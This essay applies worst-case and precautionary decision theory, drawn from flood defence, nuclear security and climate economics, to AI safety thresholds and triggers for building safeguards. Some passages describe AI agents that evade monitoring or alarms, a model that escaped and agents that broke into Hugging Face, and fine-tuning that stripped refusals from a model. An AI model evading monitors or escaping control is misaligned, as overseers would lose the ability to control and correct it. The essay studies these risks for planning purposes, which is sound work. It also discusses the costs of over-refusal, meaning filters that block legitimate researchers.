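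Finkel also pointed out that choosing a best estimate involves a value judgement about how bad it would be to err in either direction. A very high value can matter a great deal even if it is unlikely. In a sample of 5,000 Pennsylvania homes, the level of radon, a radioactive gas, averaged about 10 picocuries per litre, but only a fifth of the homes exceeded that average. An official who planned for the typical home would therefore have missed most of the danger.

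His reply is persuasive about averages, but hidden caution offsets an omitted danger only if both affect the same safeguard. Extra height protected the Dutch dikes against high water, but it did almost nothing for a dike standing on weak soil. Similarly, an AI developer who assumes that an agent will attack very quickly may build a very fast alarm and still have no defence against an agent that the alarm can't detect.

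Nichols and Zeckhauser disagreed with Finkel less than their titles suggest, since both sides wanted assessors to show the full range of uncertainty. A planner can use an honest estimate for each factor, add one margin at the end, and record its size and purpose so that colleagues can see it and debate it.

### Three rules for one decision

Suppose an AI developer has a new model with a 2 per cent chance of being dangerous. It can release the model to everyone, release it only to approved users, or hold it back. The costs below are invented and are in millions of dollars.

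| Action | If harmless | If dangerous | Expected cost | Worst cost | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 0 | 1,000 | 20 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Release to approved users | 40 | 300 | 45 | 300 | 100 |
| Hold back | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

Expected value weights each loss by its probability and favours a full release. Full release has the lowest expected loss until the chance of danger passes 5.4 per cent. Limited release is then the best option up to 62 per cent, and holding the model back is best only above that.

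Maximin means choosing the action whose worst result is least bad, which here means holding the model back. Because the rule doesn't use probabilities, the choice would be the same if the chance of danger were one in a billion.

Minimax regret compares each action with the one that would have been best in hindsight. If the model is dangerous, holding it back costs 200 and a full release costs 1,000, so a full release has a regret of 800. Limited release has the smallest maximum regret, but adding an option that no rule favors can change the choice. Suppose the developer could also withdraw the model permanently, which costs 350 if the model is harmless but nothing if it is dangerous, because the government pays compensation. The lowest possible cost if the model is dangerous then falls from 200 to zero. This raises the maximum regret of limited release to 300, and minimax regret now favors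 holding back.

Expected value works well for someone who faces many similar risks, because good and bad luck average out. Van Dantzig doubted that a country faces enough comparable floods for that to happen. He also thought that if the flooded area exceeded some unknown size, the survivors would have too few resources to reclaim the land, and the loss would jump. A company that takes a 2 per cent risk of ruin with each new model has only about an even chance of surviving 35 of them, even if the average return is high.

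*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons to give the worst case extra weight. The first is that people may not trust their probabilities. If the chance that the model is dangerous could be anywhere from 1 to 10 per cent, a developer who assumes the worst uses 10 per cent, which gives limited release the lowest expected loss. The second is that people may care more about the bad outcome even when they know its probability. More research could remove the first reason but wouldn't affect the second.

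### When should the worst case decide?

Few people would use maximin for every decision, since it would keep them from crossing a road. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed four conditions for using it, in a 2006 paper that Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024) call seminal in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*. He took three from John Rawls: the decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what maximin guarantees, and the other actions could lead to outcomes they can't accept. Gardiner added that the outcomes have to be realistic. Hopster explains this as a minimum level of plausibility, without which people would have to guard against any catastrophe anyone could imagine.

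Advanced AI fits some of these conditions better than others. Nobody has reliable probabilities for a loss of control, and most people would find human extinction unacceptable. But many people care a great deal about the gains, such as new medicines, so the second condition is in dispute. That condition is easier to meet for a single decision, such as delaying one model by two months to test it, because the developer gives up little that it can't have later.

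Caution can also have a terrible worst case. If a careful developer holds back a release and a careless one takes its place, the result might be as bad as the one the careful developer wanted to avoid. Under maximin, releasing and holding back then rank equally. Whoever raises this objection has to show that the scenario is realistic too, since otherwise any developer could use an imaginary rival to excuse any release.

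Gardiner's critics doubt that one rule can cover every case. *There is no core to precaution* argues that a few practices from navigation match people's intuitions better than his principle does. This seems right for ordinary planning. A captain, for example, slows down in fog without comparing worst cases. But a written rule is more useful when an organisation has to explain why it spent millions preparing for something that didn't happen.

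### The dismal theorem

Writing about climate change in 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that extreme risks could make the expected-value approach fail completely. His result, which he called the dismal theorem, concerns how much people today should give up to secure a little more for a future that might be catastrophically poor.

An extra dollar is worth more to someone who has less. Suppose its value quadruples each time a person's income halves. Suppose also that there is a one-in-100 chance that a disaster halves everyone's income, a one-in-200 chance that it cuts income to a quarter, a one-in-400 chance that it cuts income to an eighth, and so on. Each further step is half as likely but makes the extra dollar worth four times as much, so it adds twice as much to the dollar's expected value as the step before. That expected value therefore has no limit, and people should apparently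 give up everything they can spare for that dollar.

In Weitzman's version, the heavy tail comes from ignorance. Even if the climate's true response follows a thin-tailed distribution, people have to estimate its spread from limited data, and their forecast has a heavy tail once they allow for the chance that the spread is larger than it looks.

William Nordhaus, another economist, answered that the theorem holds only if the tail is heavy enough and the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as income approaches zero. If each further halving in the example were one-tenth as likely as the last, each step would add less than the one before, and securing a dollar for the future would be worth only about $1.06 today. Nordhaus also doubted that people value survival without limit, because they accept small risks of death for modest benefits, and societies don't spend everything they have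 on preventing asteroid strikes.

A limit on how poor people can become also makes the total finite, but the limit then determines the total. In the example, the dollar is worth about $42 if income can't fall below about a thousandth of today's level, and about $42,000 if income can fall to a millionth. Weitzman recognised this difficulty, and we couldn't learn the right limit from any temperature record.

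Nordhaus seems right that the theorem doesn't require anyone to spend without limit. But Weitzman's warning still applies to estimates of the expected loss from AI, which may depend mostly on an assumption about the worst outcome. A planner can test this by changing that assumption tenfold. If the best action stays the same, the calculation is useful despite the uncertainty. If the best action changes, the choice depends on the planner's judgement about catastrophe, and the planner should say so.

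### Acting on what tests can't rule out

AI developers have adopted a milder form of worst-case reasoning. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks, as having reached its High threshold for biology, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's general policy has been to treat a model as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence.

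OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better tools or better ways of asking. This is like treating the highest past flood as a lower bound on how high the water can rise. A low score might mean that the model lacks an ability, or that the testers didn't know how to bring it out.

In August 2026 OpenAI applied the same reasoning to a higher threshold. It paused some of its work on Astra, a model still in development, because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. In September, *Path to Astra* named Astra the first OpenAI model to reach that level. The precaution came a few weeks before the final classification, while OpenAI could still change how it was handling the model.

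The phrase "cannot rule out" doesn't indicate how likely the danger is. One developer could use it when it believes the chance is 40 per cent, and another when it believes the chance is one in 1,000. The phrase may also apply to more models over time, because once a model succeeds at every test meant to show it is too weak to be dangerous, its developer can't rule out the danger. All the developer's best models then end up in the same category. The category would no longer help anyone decide which model needs attention first, which is the problem Nichols and Zeckhauser found at the EPA.

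### Testing the most dangerous version

A company can add safeguards later to a model it offers through its own website, but not to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI therefore tested how dangerous someone could make the larger one. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model, meaning they trained it further, to make it as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks and to stop it refusing harmful requests.

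Their worst case was limited to an attacker who had technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing time but could not build such a model from scratch. They excluded attackers who could, because those attackers would have little need for OpenAI's model.

Even the altered model generally scored below o3, a model that OpenAI had placed below the High threshold. It matched or slightly beat o3 on a few biology tests, but it was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In simulated computer networks, neither model completed an attack without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached High in either field.

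Wallace and colleagues also asked how much releasing gpt-oss would add to what people could already download. On most biology tests, another open model scored about as well as gpt-oss. They hadn't given the other models the extra training they gave gpt-oss, so the comparison probably overstated how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them.

The absolute result could also understate the risk. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training data were limited and their tools simple, and that an attacker might restore knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out. Their worst case was the most dangerous version that one skilled team managed to produce. A margin between that version and the threshold is therefore still necessary, especially since nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it.

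They warned against looking only at the risk each model adds. If ten developers in turn each release a model 5 per cent more dangerous than the last, each can call its contribution small, but the tenth model is 63 per cent more dangerous than the one that preceded the first. Somebody has to compare each model with a fixed limit as well as with its rivals.

### What a trial with real people found

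Tests of a model's knowledge don't show whether that knowledge helps anyone in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a trial to measure this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together simulate producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned each person to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. The models ran without their usual safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

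Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). A difference that small could easily be due to chance. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells, the task people most often completed, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

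After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data fit a modest benefit best, but they are also consistent with AI slightly lowering the chance of success or more than doubling it.

The trial had little power to detect an effect because so few people succeeded. Its designers had expected 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to succeed. At the success rate they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

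Suppose someone believed beforehand that there was a 30 per cent chance that AI doubled a novice's odds of completing the core tasks, and a 70 per cent chance that it made no difference. Four successes with AI and five without are about 2.4 times as likely if AI makes no difference, so that person should lower the 30 per cent to about 15. The better results on individual steps would justify a smaller reduction.

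OpenAI had classified ChatGPT Agent as High while the trial was still running. Anthropic, another AI developer, had already released Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, in May 2025. It released the model with stronger safeguards because it couldn't rule out a similar danger. These precautions were reasonable given what the companies knew at the time, even if critics could say the trial shows they were unnecessary. Biology specialists and experienced forecasters then expected success rates of 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without.

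The result is a reason to revise the estimate. It suggests that high scores on written tests overstated how much those models would help a beginner at a laboratory bench, and developers who rely on such tests should adjust for that. It gives much less information about later models, or about trained people, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be suitable as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". An average over 77 volunteers also can't show how much AI would help the most able and determined person among many thousands.

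### Counting false alarms and misses

Whether a fall from 30 to 15 per cent should change anyone's decision depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. As with stopping a test after an alert, a precaution that costs C and would prevent a harm of M is worth taking when the chance of danger is greater than

C / M

If safeguards cost $100 million and a dangerous model without them would cause $2 billion of harm, the cut-off is 5 per cent, and the developer should keep the safeguards before and after the trial. If the safeguards cost $400 million, the cut-off is 20 per cent, and the trial would be a good reason to relax them. If the safeguards would prevent only half the harm, each cut-off doubles.

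OpenAI has revealed some of what its precautions cost. The monitoring it introduced for its most capable models adds about 20 per cent to the computing they need, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). That would add $200 million to a training run with a $1 billion computing bill. OpenAI also lost two weeks of training to the pause in August. If the models would have behaved well anyway, the monitoring and the pause were unnecessary.

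False alarms also harm people outside the company. A filter that blocks dangerous biology questions also blocks some vaccine researchers, and a model that refuses to discuss attacks is less useful to people who defend computer networks. A developer's accounts rarely include these harms, so C is probably higher than the company thinks.

The breach of July 2026 is an example of a miss. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that escaped because, as its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained, the company had underestimated what the model could do. It saved money on monitoring but then had to pay for the investigation, the repairs and the pause. Nobody has published the total cost. The harm was small compared with the catastrophes that planners worry about, for which M is so large that even a chance well below 1 per cent could justify an expensive precaution.

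A developer can usually correct a false alarm by testing further and removing the safeguard, having lost some time and money, but may be unable to correct a missed danger, particularly if anyone can download the model. This is a good reason to prefer the false alarm when the estimated harms of the two errors are similar.

False alarms are harder to recognise than misses. If a developer restricts a model and nothing bad happens, the restriction may have worked or may never have been necessary, and outsiders can't tell which. Misses tend to be obvious, so a developer that learns only from what goes wrong will keep adding precautions and seldom remove one. The biology trial was valuable partly because the researchers switched the safeguards off in a controlled setting and looked at what people could do without them. A developer that classifies a model as dangerous because it can't rule the danger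 out could, at the same time, name the experiment that would change the classification.

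## How should the worst case for now differ from the worst case for later?

A plan for the present has to last only until the next review, and then for as long as it takes to build a replacement. Suppose an AI developer reviews its safeguards every three months and needs six months to install a stronger one. If its models outgrow a safeguard the day after a review, the developer may not notice for three months, and then needs six more to respond. Its worst-case bound for now should cover the worst that could happen in those nine months, including through any capabilities its models gain in that time.

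A worst case for five years ahead is much harder to estimate, and a safeguard built for it today might turn out to be the wrong one. Planners can still use that worst case to check that they aren't ruling out a defence they may need later. For example, a hospital doesn't have to run on paper this year, but its managers should think carefully before letting go of the last people who know how to do it.

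### Planning for a rising sea

The storm that broke the Dutch dikes in 1953 also flooded the Thames Estuary. Planning and building the Thames Barrier and the defences around it took 30 years, according to *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* (Ramsbottom and Reeder, 2008). The barrier's designers gave it a useful life of 60 years, based on climate assumptions from the early 1970s. GIZ (2024), a German development agency, puts the lead time for another major change, meaning the time between deciding on a safeguard and having it in place, at 20 to 30 years.

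With such a long lead time, London can't wait until the water is too high, but nobody knows how fast it will rise. The planners of Thames Estuary 2100, a project of England's Environment Agency, expected the highest tides to rise by about 90 centimetres by 2100. They also prepared an extreme scenario of 4.2 metres, which they soon lowered to 2.7 metres after further research. If London had immediately begun building for 4.2 metres, it would have paid for 1.5 metres more protection than its planners later thought it could need this century.

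The planners instead used the extreme scenario to check whether London would ever run out of options. Ramsbottom and Reeder describe a series of possible steps. The city could first raise its walls and improve the barrier. Later it could turn the barrier's gates beyond their usual closed position, or let some land flood to store water. After that it could build a new barrier, and finally a barrage that would shut out the tide altogether. Since these options could handle even the extreme scenario, the planners could leave the most expensive works for later, as long as they reserved land for them and laid foundations that could carry higher walls.

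Each step depends on a measurement. According to Climate London's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021), the defences downstream of the barrier have to be raised by 0.3 or 0.6 metres once the water level with a one-in-1,000 chance of occurring each year at Southend passes 5.24 metres above the national reference level. The barrier itself becomes less reliable if it closes more than about 70 times a year. Before that happens, the city has to raise the walls upriver so that the barrier can stay open on more tides. An AI developer could similarly count how many alerts its reviewers examine each day, and hire more people before the reviewers start to miss things.

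The planners set the date for a decision by working back from when the water is expected to reach the threshold. Suppose the water is 40 centimetres below the threshold and rising by 8 millimetres a year. It will reach the threshold in 50 years, so if the works take 25 years, the planners have 25 years to decide. But if the water might rise by 12 millimetres a year, it could reach the threshold in about 33 years, and they should decide within about eight years. Ramsbottom and Reeder recommend using the earlier date to allow for the uncertainty.

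The Environment Agency reviews its measurements every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. The first full update, in 2023, moved several deadlines, which the agency lists in *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. London now has to upgrade the defences upstream of the barrier by 2050 instead of 2065. It also has to choose the barrier's successor by 2040 instead of 2050, to leave enough time for planning and approval before construction. The new works still have to be ready by 2070.

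The agency had also underestimated how long some of the work would take, a mistake that can make a plan late even if its forecast of the danger is right. It had allowed five years to plan the downstream upgrades and now allows 10 to 15. The upgrades are still due by 2040, so planning has to start between 2025 and 2030 instead of 2035, even before allowing for construction.

### A sequence of safeguards

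*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out a general method for plans of this kind. Planners first define success in measurable terms. In an example about the IJsselmeer, a large Dutch lake, success meant no floods for 100 years, a water shortage no more than about once a decade, and no harm to nature. The planners compare these targets with present conditions and a range of possible futures to see when the current policy would fall short. They then list possible actions and estimate how long each would keep meeting the targets.

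An action reaches its tipping point when it no longer meets the targets. The date when this happens is its sell-by date, which comes sooner in some futures than in others. Planners need only a rough estimate of this date, such as one that an action will last about 50 years, with a minimum of 40 and a maximum of 60.

The planners next join the actions into pathways, in which a new action takes over when the previous one reaches its tipping point. They draw the pathways like lines on a metro map, with stations where they can change from one to another. From the map they choose two to four pathways that suit people with different priorities. They add measures to keep those pathways open, decide what to monitor, and set the values that will trigger the next action. They carry out the immediate actions and start monitoring now, and leave the other actions until a trigger value is reached.

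Haasnoot and colleagues estimated that the current policy for the IJsselmeer would last about 30 years, and that improving it would add about ten more. They also found that some choices ruled out others. If the government dealt with a rising sea by installing huge pumps and keeping the lake at its present level, it could no longer store extra fresh water by letting the lake rise. An official in charge of flood safety might choose the pumps without realising that the country would lose a way to get through a drought.

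The evidence for the method is still thin. Haasnoot and colleagues call their example a first tentative test, and they assumed that the climate and the economy would change at a steady rate. Nobody can observe how a country would have fared under a different hundred-year plan. Still, the method requires planners to say in advance when each safeguard will stop being enough, which ordinary safety plans often leave out.

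An AI developer could also identify the point at which each of its safeguards would stop working. Monitoring a model's chain of thought, for example, works only while the model can't reliably hide its intentions from the monitor. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework divides the danger of losing control into three tiers, and the second includes the ability to evade this kind of monitoring. The developer would therefore need a replacement safeguard before a model reached the second tier. OpenAI describes most of these tiers as exploratory, and they would need much more precise tests before anyone could use them as triggers for replacing a safeguard.

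### A worst case that followed the attacks

American nuclear plants have to defend themselves against a design-basis threat, an attack by a stated number of people with stated weapons and tactics. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets the threat and keeps the details secret. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, explains that the threat is the attack the NRC thinks a plant must be ready for today, rather than the largest attack possible.

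The NRC has reviewed this bound twice a year since setting it in the late 1970s, but by 2006 had revised it only twice, each time after an attack. In 1993 terrorists set off a vehicle bomb at the World Trade Center, and an intruder drove into the grounds of a nuclear plant. The NRC then added vehicle bombs to the bound. After 11 September 2001 it assumed more attackers, more kinds of weapon and a larger bomb.

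The NRC issued that second revision in April 2003 and gave the plants until the end of October 2004, just over three years after the attacks, to comply. In the meantime, the plants tightened security in other ways, such as stricter rules on who could enter. By November 2005, the NRC had staged mock attacks to test the new defences at only 20 of the 65 sites.

The Thames planners can track the sea's rise toward a threshold, but the NRC had nothing comparable to track. Its analysts relied mostly on past attacks. They based the number of attackers on the size of known terrorist cells around the world, and the size of the bomb on earlier vehicle bombs. They left out attackers arriving by air because terrorists had seldom attacked fixed sites that way.

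GAO found the process generally logical but criticised how the NRC decided on the final version of the threat. The analysts had shown a draft to the nuclear industry, which objected that some weapons would be too expensive to defend against, or that stopping them was the government's responsibility. The analysts then dropped some of the weapons. NRC officials said that further study of the intelligence had changed their minds, but GAO thought the process made it look as though the industry had. The NRC's commissioners later removed two more weapons that the analysts thought terrorists could plausibly use. They said a private security force couldn't reasonably be expected to defend against everything, but they had no written criteria for what was reasonable.

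Cost is a legitimate reason to limit what plants must defend against. The industry estimated that it had spent over $1.2 billion on security since the attacks, or about $18 million a site. But if an official lowers the estimate of the threat because the defence is expensive, readers of the final document will think the attackers are weaker than the analysts believe. The NRC could have recorded what attackers might plausibly do separately from what the plants had to stop, and named who would deal with the rest.

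GAO recommended that a different office collect the industry's comments, and that the commissioners write down the factors they used and how they weighed them. GAO later recorded both recommendations as implemented. For the second, it cited a 2007 rule that added cyberattacks and bombs carried by boat and clarified which attacks were the government's responsibility. The rule helps, but it isn't the written account of factors and weights that GAO had recommended.

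Congress had ordered the new rule in 2005. According to the Congressional Research Service (2006), the proposed version also assumed that attackers might form several teams and use several entrances. After the attacks of 2001, the NRC had concluded that several cells probably wouldn't all attack the same plant. An AI developer that tests its safeguards against one agent at a time similarly assumes that its adversaries won't work together.

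### When to start building a safeguard

AI developers are better placed than the NRC in one respect, because they can measure how quickly their models improve. They can therefore set a trigger point, the measured value at which they must start building a safeguard to have it ready in time. If capability doubles every D months and a safeguard takes L months to build, capability will grow by a factor of 2^(L/D) during construction. The developer has to start when capability reaches

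limit / 2^(L/D)

where the limit is the most capable model that the present safeguard can handle.

METR publishes a widely used measure of capability, the time horizon. In its January 2026 figures, the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic later reported doubling times of about four months. The table shows how far below the limit a developer would have to start at each rate.

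| Lead time | Doubling in 196 days | Doubling in four months | Doubling in 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 6 months | 1.9 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| 12 months | 3.6 | 8 | 17 |
| 24 months | 13 | 64 | 295 |

Suppose a developer trusts its monitoring for models with a time horizon of up to 40 hours, and a better system would take a year to build. If the horizon doubles every 196 days, the developer should start building when the horizon reaches 11 hours. If it doubles every four months, the developer should start at five hours, and if it doubles every 89 days, at about two hours and 20 minutes. At any of these rates, a developer that waited until its models neared 40 hours would start almost a year too late.

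A developer that can't tell which rate will continue should probably assume the fastest believable one. If it assumes 89 days and the true figure is four months, it starts a little over four months earlier than necessary, which costs some money. If it assumes four months and the true figure is 89 days, the safeguard is more than three months late, and the developer is exposed during that time.

The rule also has to allow for the gap between tests. If the developer tests its models every three months, capability could pass the trigger just after a test and keep growing until the next one. With a lead time of a year and a doubling every four months, the factor rises from 8 to about 13. If the tests might also underestimate the models by half, it rises to about 27.

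Sometimes the trigger has already passed. The longest lead time that a developer can still afford is

D × log₂(limit / present capability)

If the limit is 40 hours, current models are at 10, and capability doubles every four months, models will reach the limit in eight months. A safeguard that takes a year will be four months late. The developer then has to find something quicker or hold back its more capable models until the safeguard is ready.

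Shortening a safeguard's lead time lets planners start building it much later. At a doubling every 89 days, work on a safeguard that takes a year has to start at one-seventeenth of the limit, but work on one that takes three months can wait until half of it. Planners can use a worst case for later to decide which slow preparations to make now, such as designing a system, testing a prototype or agreeing who will run it. Suppose building a safeguard costs $100 million, and an extra $10 million of preparation would cut the remaining lead time to three months. If there is a 40 per cent chance of needing the safeguard, preparing now and building only if necessary costs $50 million on average, half as much as building it at once.

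### What a time horizon measures

A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would take. A model with a four-hour horizon may finish a task that takes a person four hours in minutes. METR's tasks are mostly in software and related fields, and an examiner can usually tell whether the model has succeeded.

This makes the horizon a useful gauge of progress but only a proxy for danger. It doesn't measure whether a model would try to cause harm, or what the model could reach if it did. A model might also be excellent at long programming tasks but of little help to someone growing a virus, as the biology trial suggested for the models of mid-2025.

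Planners also can't learn much about rare successes from a time horizon set at a 50 per cent success rate. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of completing an attack that would take a skilled person 40 hours. That attack is far beyond the model's time horizon, but about ten of every 1,000 independent attempts would succeed. The break-in at Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents.

A developer can often test the dangerous ability more directly, for example by counting how many simulated networks an agent breaks into. But the trigger rule needs a measure that can keep doubling, which a score out of 100 can't do. One solution is to set the limit using tests of the dangerous ability, and use the time horizon to estimate how soon models will reach it. This works only if the dangerous ability and the time horizon improve at similar rates, which someone has to check with each new model.

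### Thresholds in AI developers' frameworks

In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain ability, or else to stop development. METR proposed policies of this kind in 2023, and the first company adopted one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published safety policies by December 2025. Nine of the policies had capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions for halting development.

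A threshold alone doesn't provide lead time, so Anthropic added a safety buffer to the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It planned to test its models each time their effective compute, which combines computing power with training efficiency, grew fourfold. It set the warning level so that a model would need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. A model just below the warning level at one test would therefore still need about 1.5 times as much effective compute to become dangerous at the next. That left little time to build safeguards, so they had to be nearly ready when the warning came, or Anthropic would have to pause.

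Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which came into force in February, dropped the company's earlier promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company now publishes regular reports on risk and a roadmap of safety goals. In the roadmap, Anthropic says it hopes that public goals will be a "forcing function" for work that many departments have to do together.

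*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that being honest about constraints is on balance better than making commitments a company won't keep in practice. The blogger Zvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Both points seem right. A promise that nobody intends to keep is harmful because it may lead governments and other companies to put off their own precautions. But when a company withdraws a promise just as it becomes hard to keep, people have less reason to believe the next one.

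The roadmap does address lead time, since work on a safeguard can start long before a model needs it. It is weaker as a limit, because missing a goal doesn't automatically stop anything. Anthropic has since strengthened outside review. In April, according to its list of changes, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company, the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. By 8 July the policy was at version 3.4.

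In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from December 2023, because the framework no longer fitted the systems the company was building. Constantin reports that one new rule requires OpenAI to run its new monitoring during all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff can apply this trigger easily, because comparing two models is simpler than deciding how dangerous each one is. But OpenAI set it only after agents at that level had broken into another company.

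OpenAI first treated a newly launched model as High for cyberattacks in February 2026, and it named Astra its first Critical model in September, about seven months later. If a safeguard for Critical models took a year to build, OpenAI would have had to start by September 2025 to have it ready, about five months before it treated any model as High. Seven months is only a rough guide to the real pace, because the first classification was a precaution. But it suggests that developers can't wait for one threshold before starting work on safeguards for the next.

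The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to plan one step ahead by defining measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. It also calls for a safety margin to account for uncertainties such as improvements in capability after the assessment, but doesn't specify its size. OpenAI commits to "appropriate safety margins" in its framework, also without specifying a size.

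A developer can use the trigger rule to calculate one. If it will review a decision in three months, needs another six months to install a stronger safeguard, and expects capability to double every four months, the safeguard in place until then must handle models almost five times as capable as today's. OpenAI already says that it records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might no longer hold. It could also record when it expects those conditions to arise and how long it would need to put the next measure in place.

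### How triggers fail

A trigger is useful only if the developer can measure when a model reaches it. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks, because it has too few tasks that long. Suppose a developer's limit is 400 hours and it needs an eightfold margin. Its trigger is then 50 hours, and METR's current tasks can't show when a model gets there. The developer could instead start work on the safeguard when a model reaches the top of the reliable range. It also has to allow time to build harder tests. If it starts writing new tasks only after a model has completed the old ones, it will be unable to measure several doublings in the length of tasks that models can complete.

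Capability can also jump. Suppose a model is just below a trigger set at one-eighth of the limit, and a new training method makes the next version five times as capable. That version is already at about 60 per cent of the limit. If capability then doubles every four months, the developer has less than three months to build a safeguard that takes a year. A larger margin would help with a jump of this size, but nobody knows how large the next jump will be.

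Unlike the Thames planners, who can't delay sea level rise, a developer can delay the use of a model that turns out far more capable than expected. It can keep the model inside the company, without tools or internet access, until the safeguard is ready. Putting an expiry date on each safeguard's approval makes this easier to enforce. A safety board could approve a safeguard for six months or until the models' time horizon has doubled, whichever comes first, rather than until somebody proves that it no longer works. If nobody renews the approval, the developer has to stop using the model for anything that depends on that safeguard. Late tests then hold up the model, so the people who want to release it have a reason to get them done.

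The hospital can't pause anybody's model. An attacker may use the most capable one available, so the hospital has to tie its triggers to the best model that any company offers or that anyone can download. It is also likely to need more lead time than a developer, since it may have to replace old equipment and train thousands of staff. It would make sense for the hospital to start earlier, though it usually knows less about what is coming. Developers could help by telling hospitals and other likely targets before they release a model that has passed a trigger.

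A company can also move the threshold as its models approach it. The company may be right that the old threshold was too cautious, because tests and safeguards do improve. But a company that loses revenue while a model waits has a strong reason to reach that conclusion. Outside reviewers can compare its reasons for the change with what it wrote when it set the threshold. They need to see the analysts' estimate before the company's managers revise it, which is roughly the separation that GAO wanted at the NRC. A three-month delay before any looser threshold takes effect would also help, by preventing a company from loosening it in the week of a launch.

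Even a developer with good triggers will sometimes be wrong about when to act, but it can limit the damage by choosing steps it can reverse. For example, if it first offers a new model to 100 approved organisations for two months, it can later widen access or withdraw the model. Suppose this delay costs $30 million and there is a 5 per cent chance that it lets the developer discover a danger that would have cost $1 billion after a full release. On average, the delay avoids $50 million in losses, which is more than it costs.

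Reversible steps have drawbacks that are easy to overlook. Temporary restrictions can last for years if nobody has a duty to remove them, and keeping every option open can become an excuse for never building anything. The Thames planners avoided this by setting a deadline for choosing the barrier's successor. An AI developer could do the same for each safeguard it puts off by recording the latest date or capability at which it must either start work on the safeguard or hold back its models.
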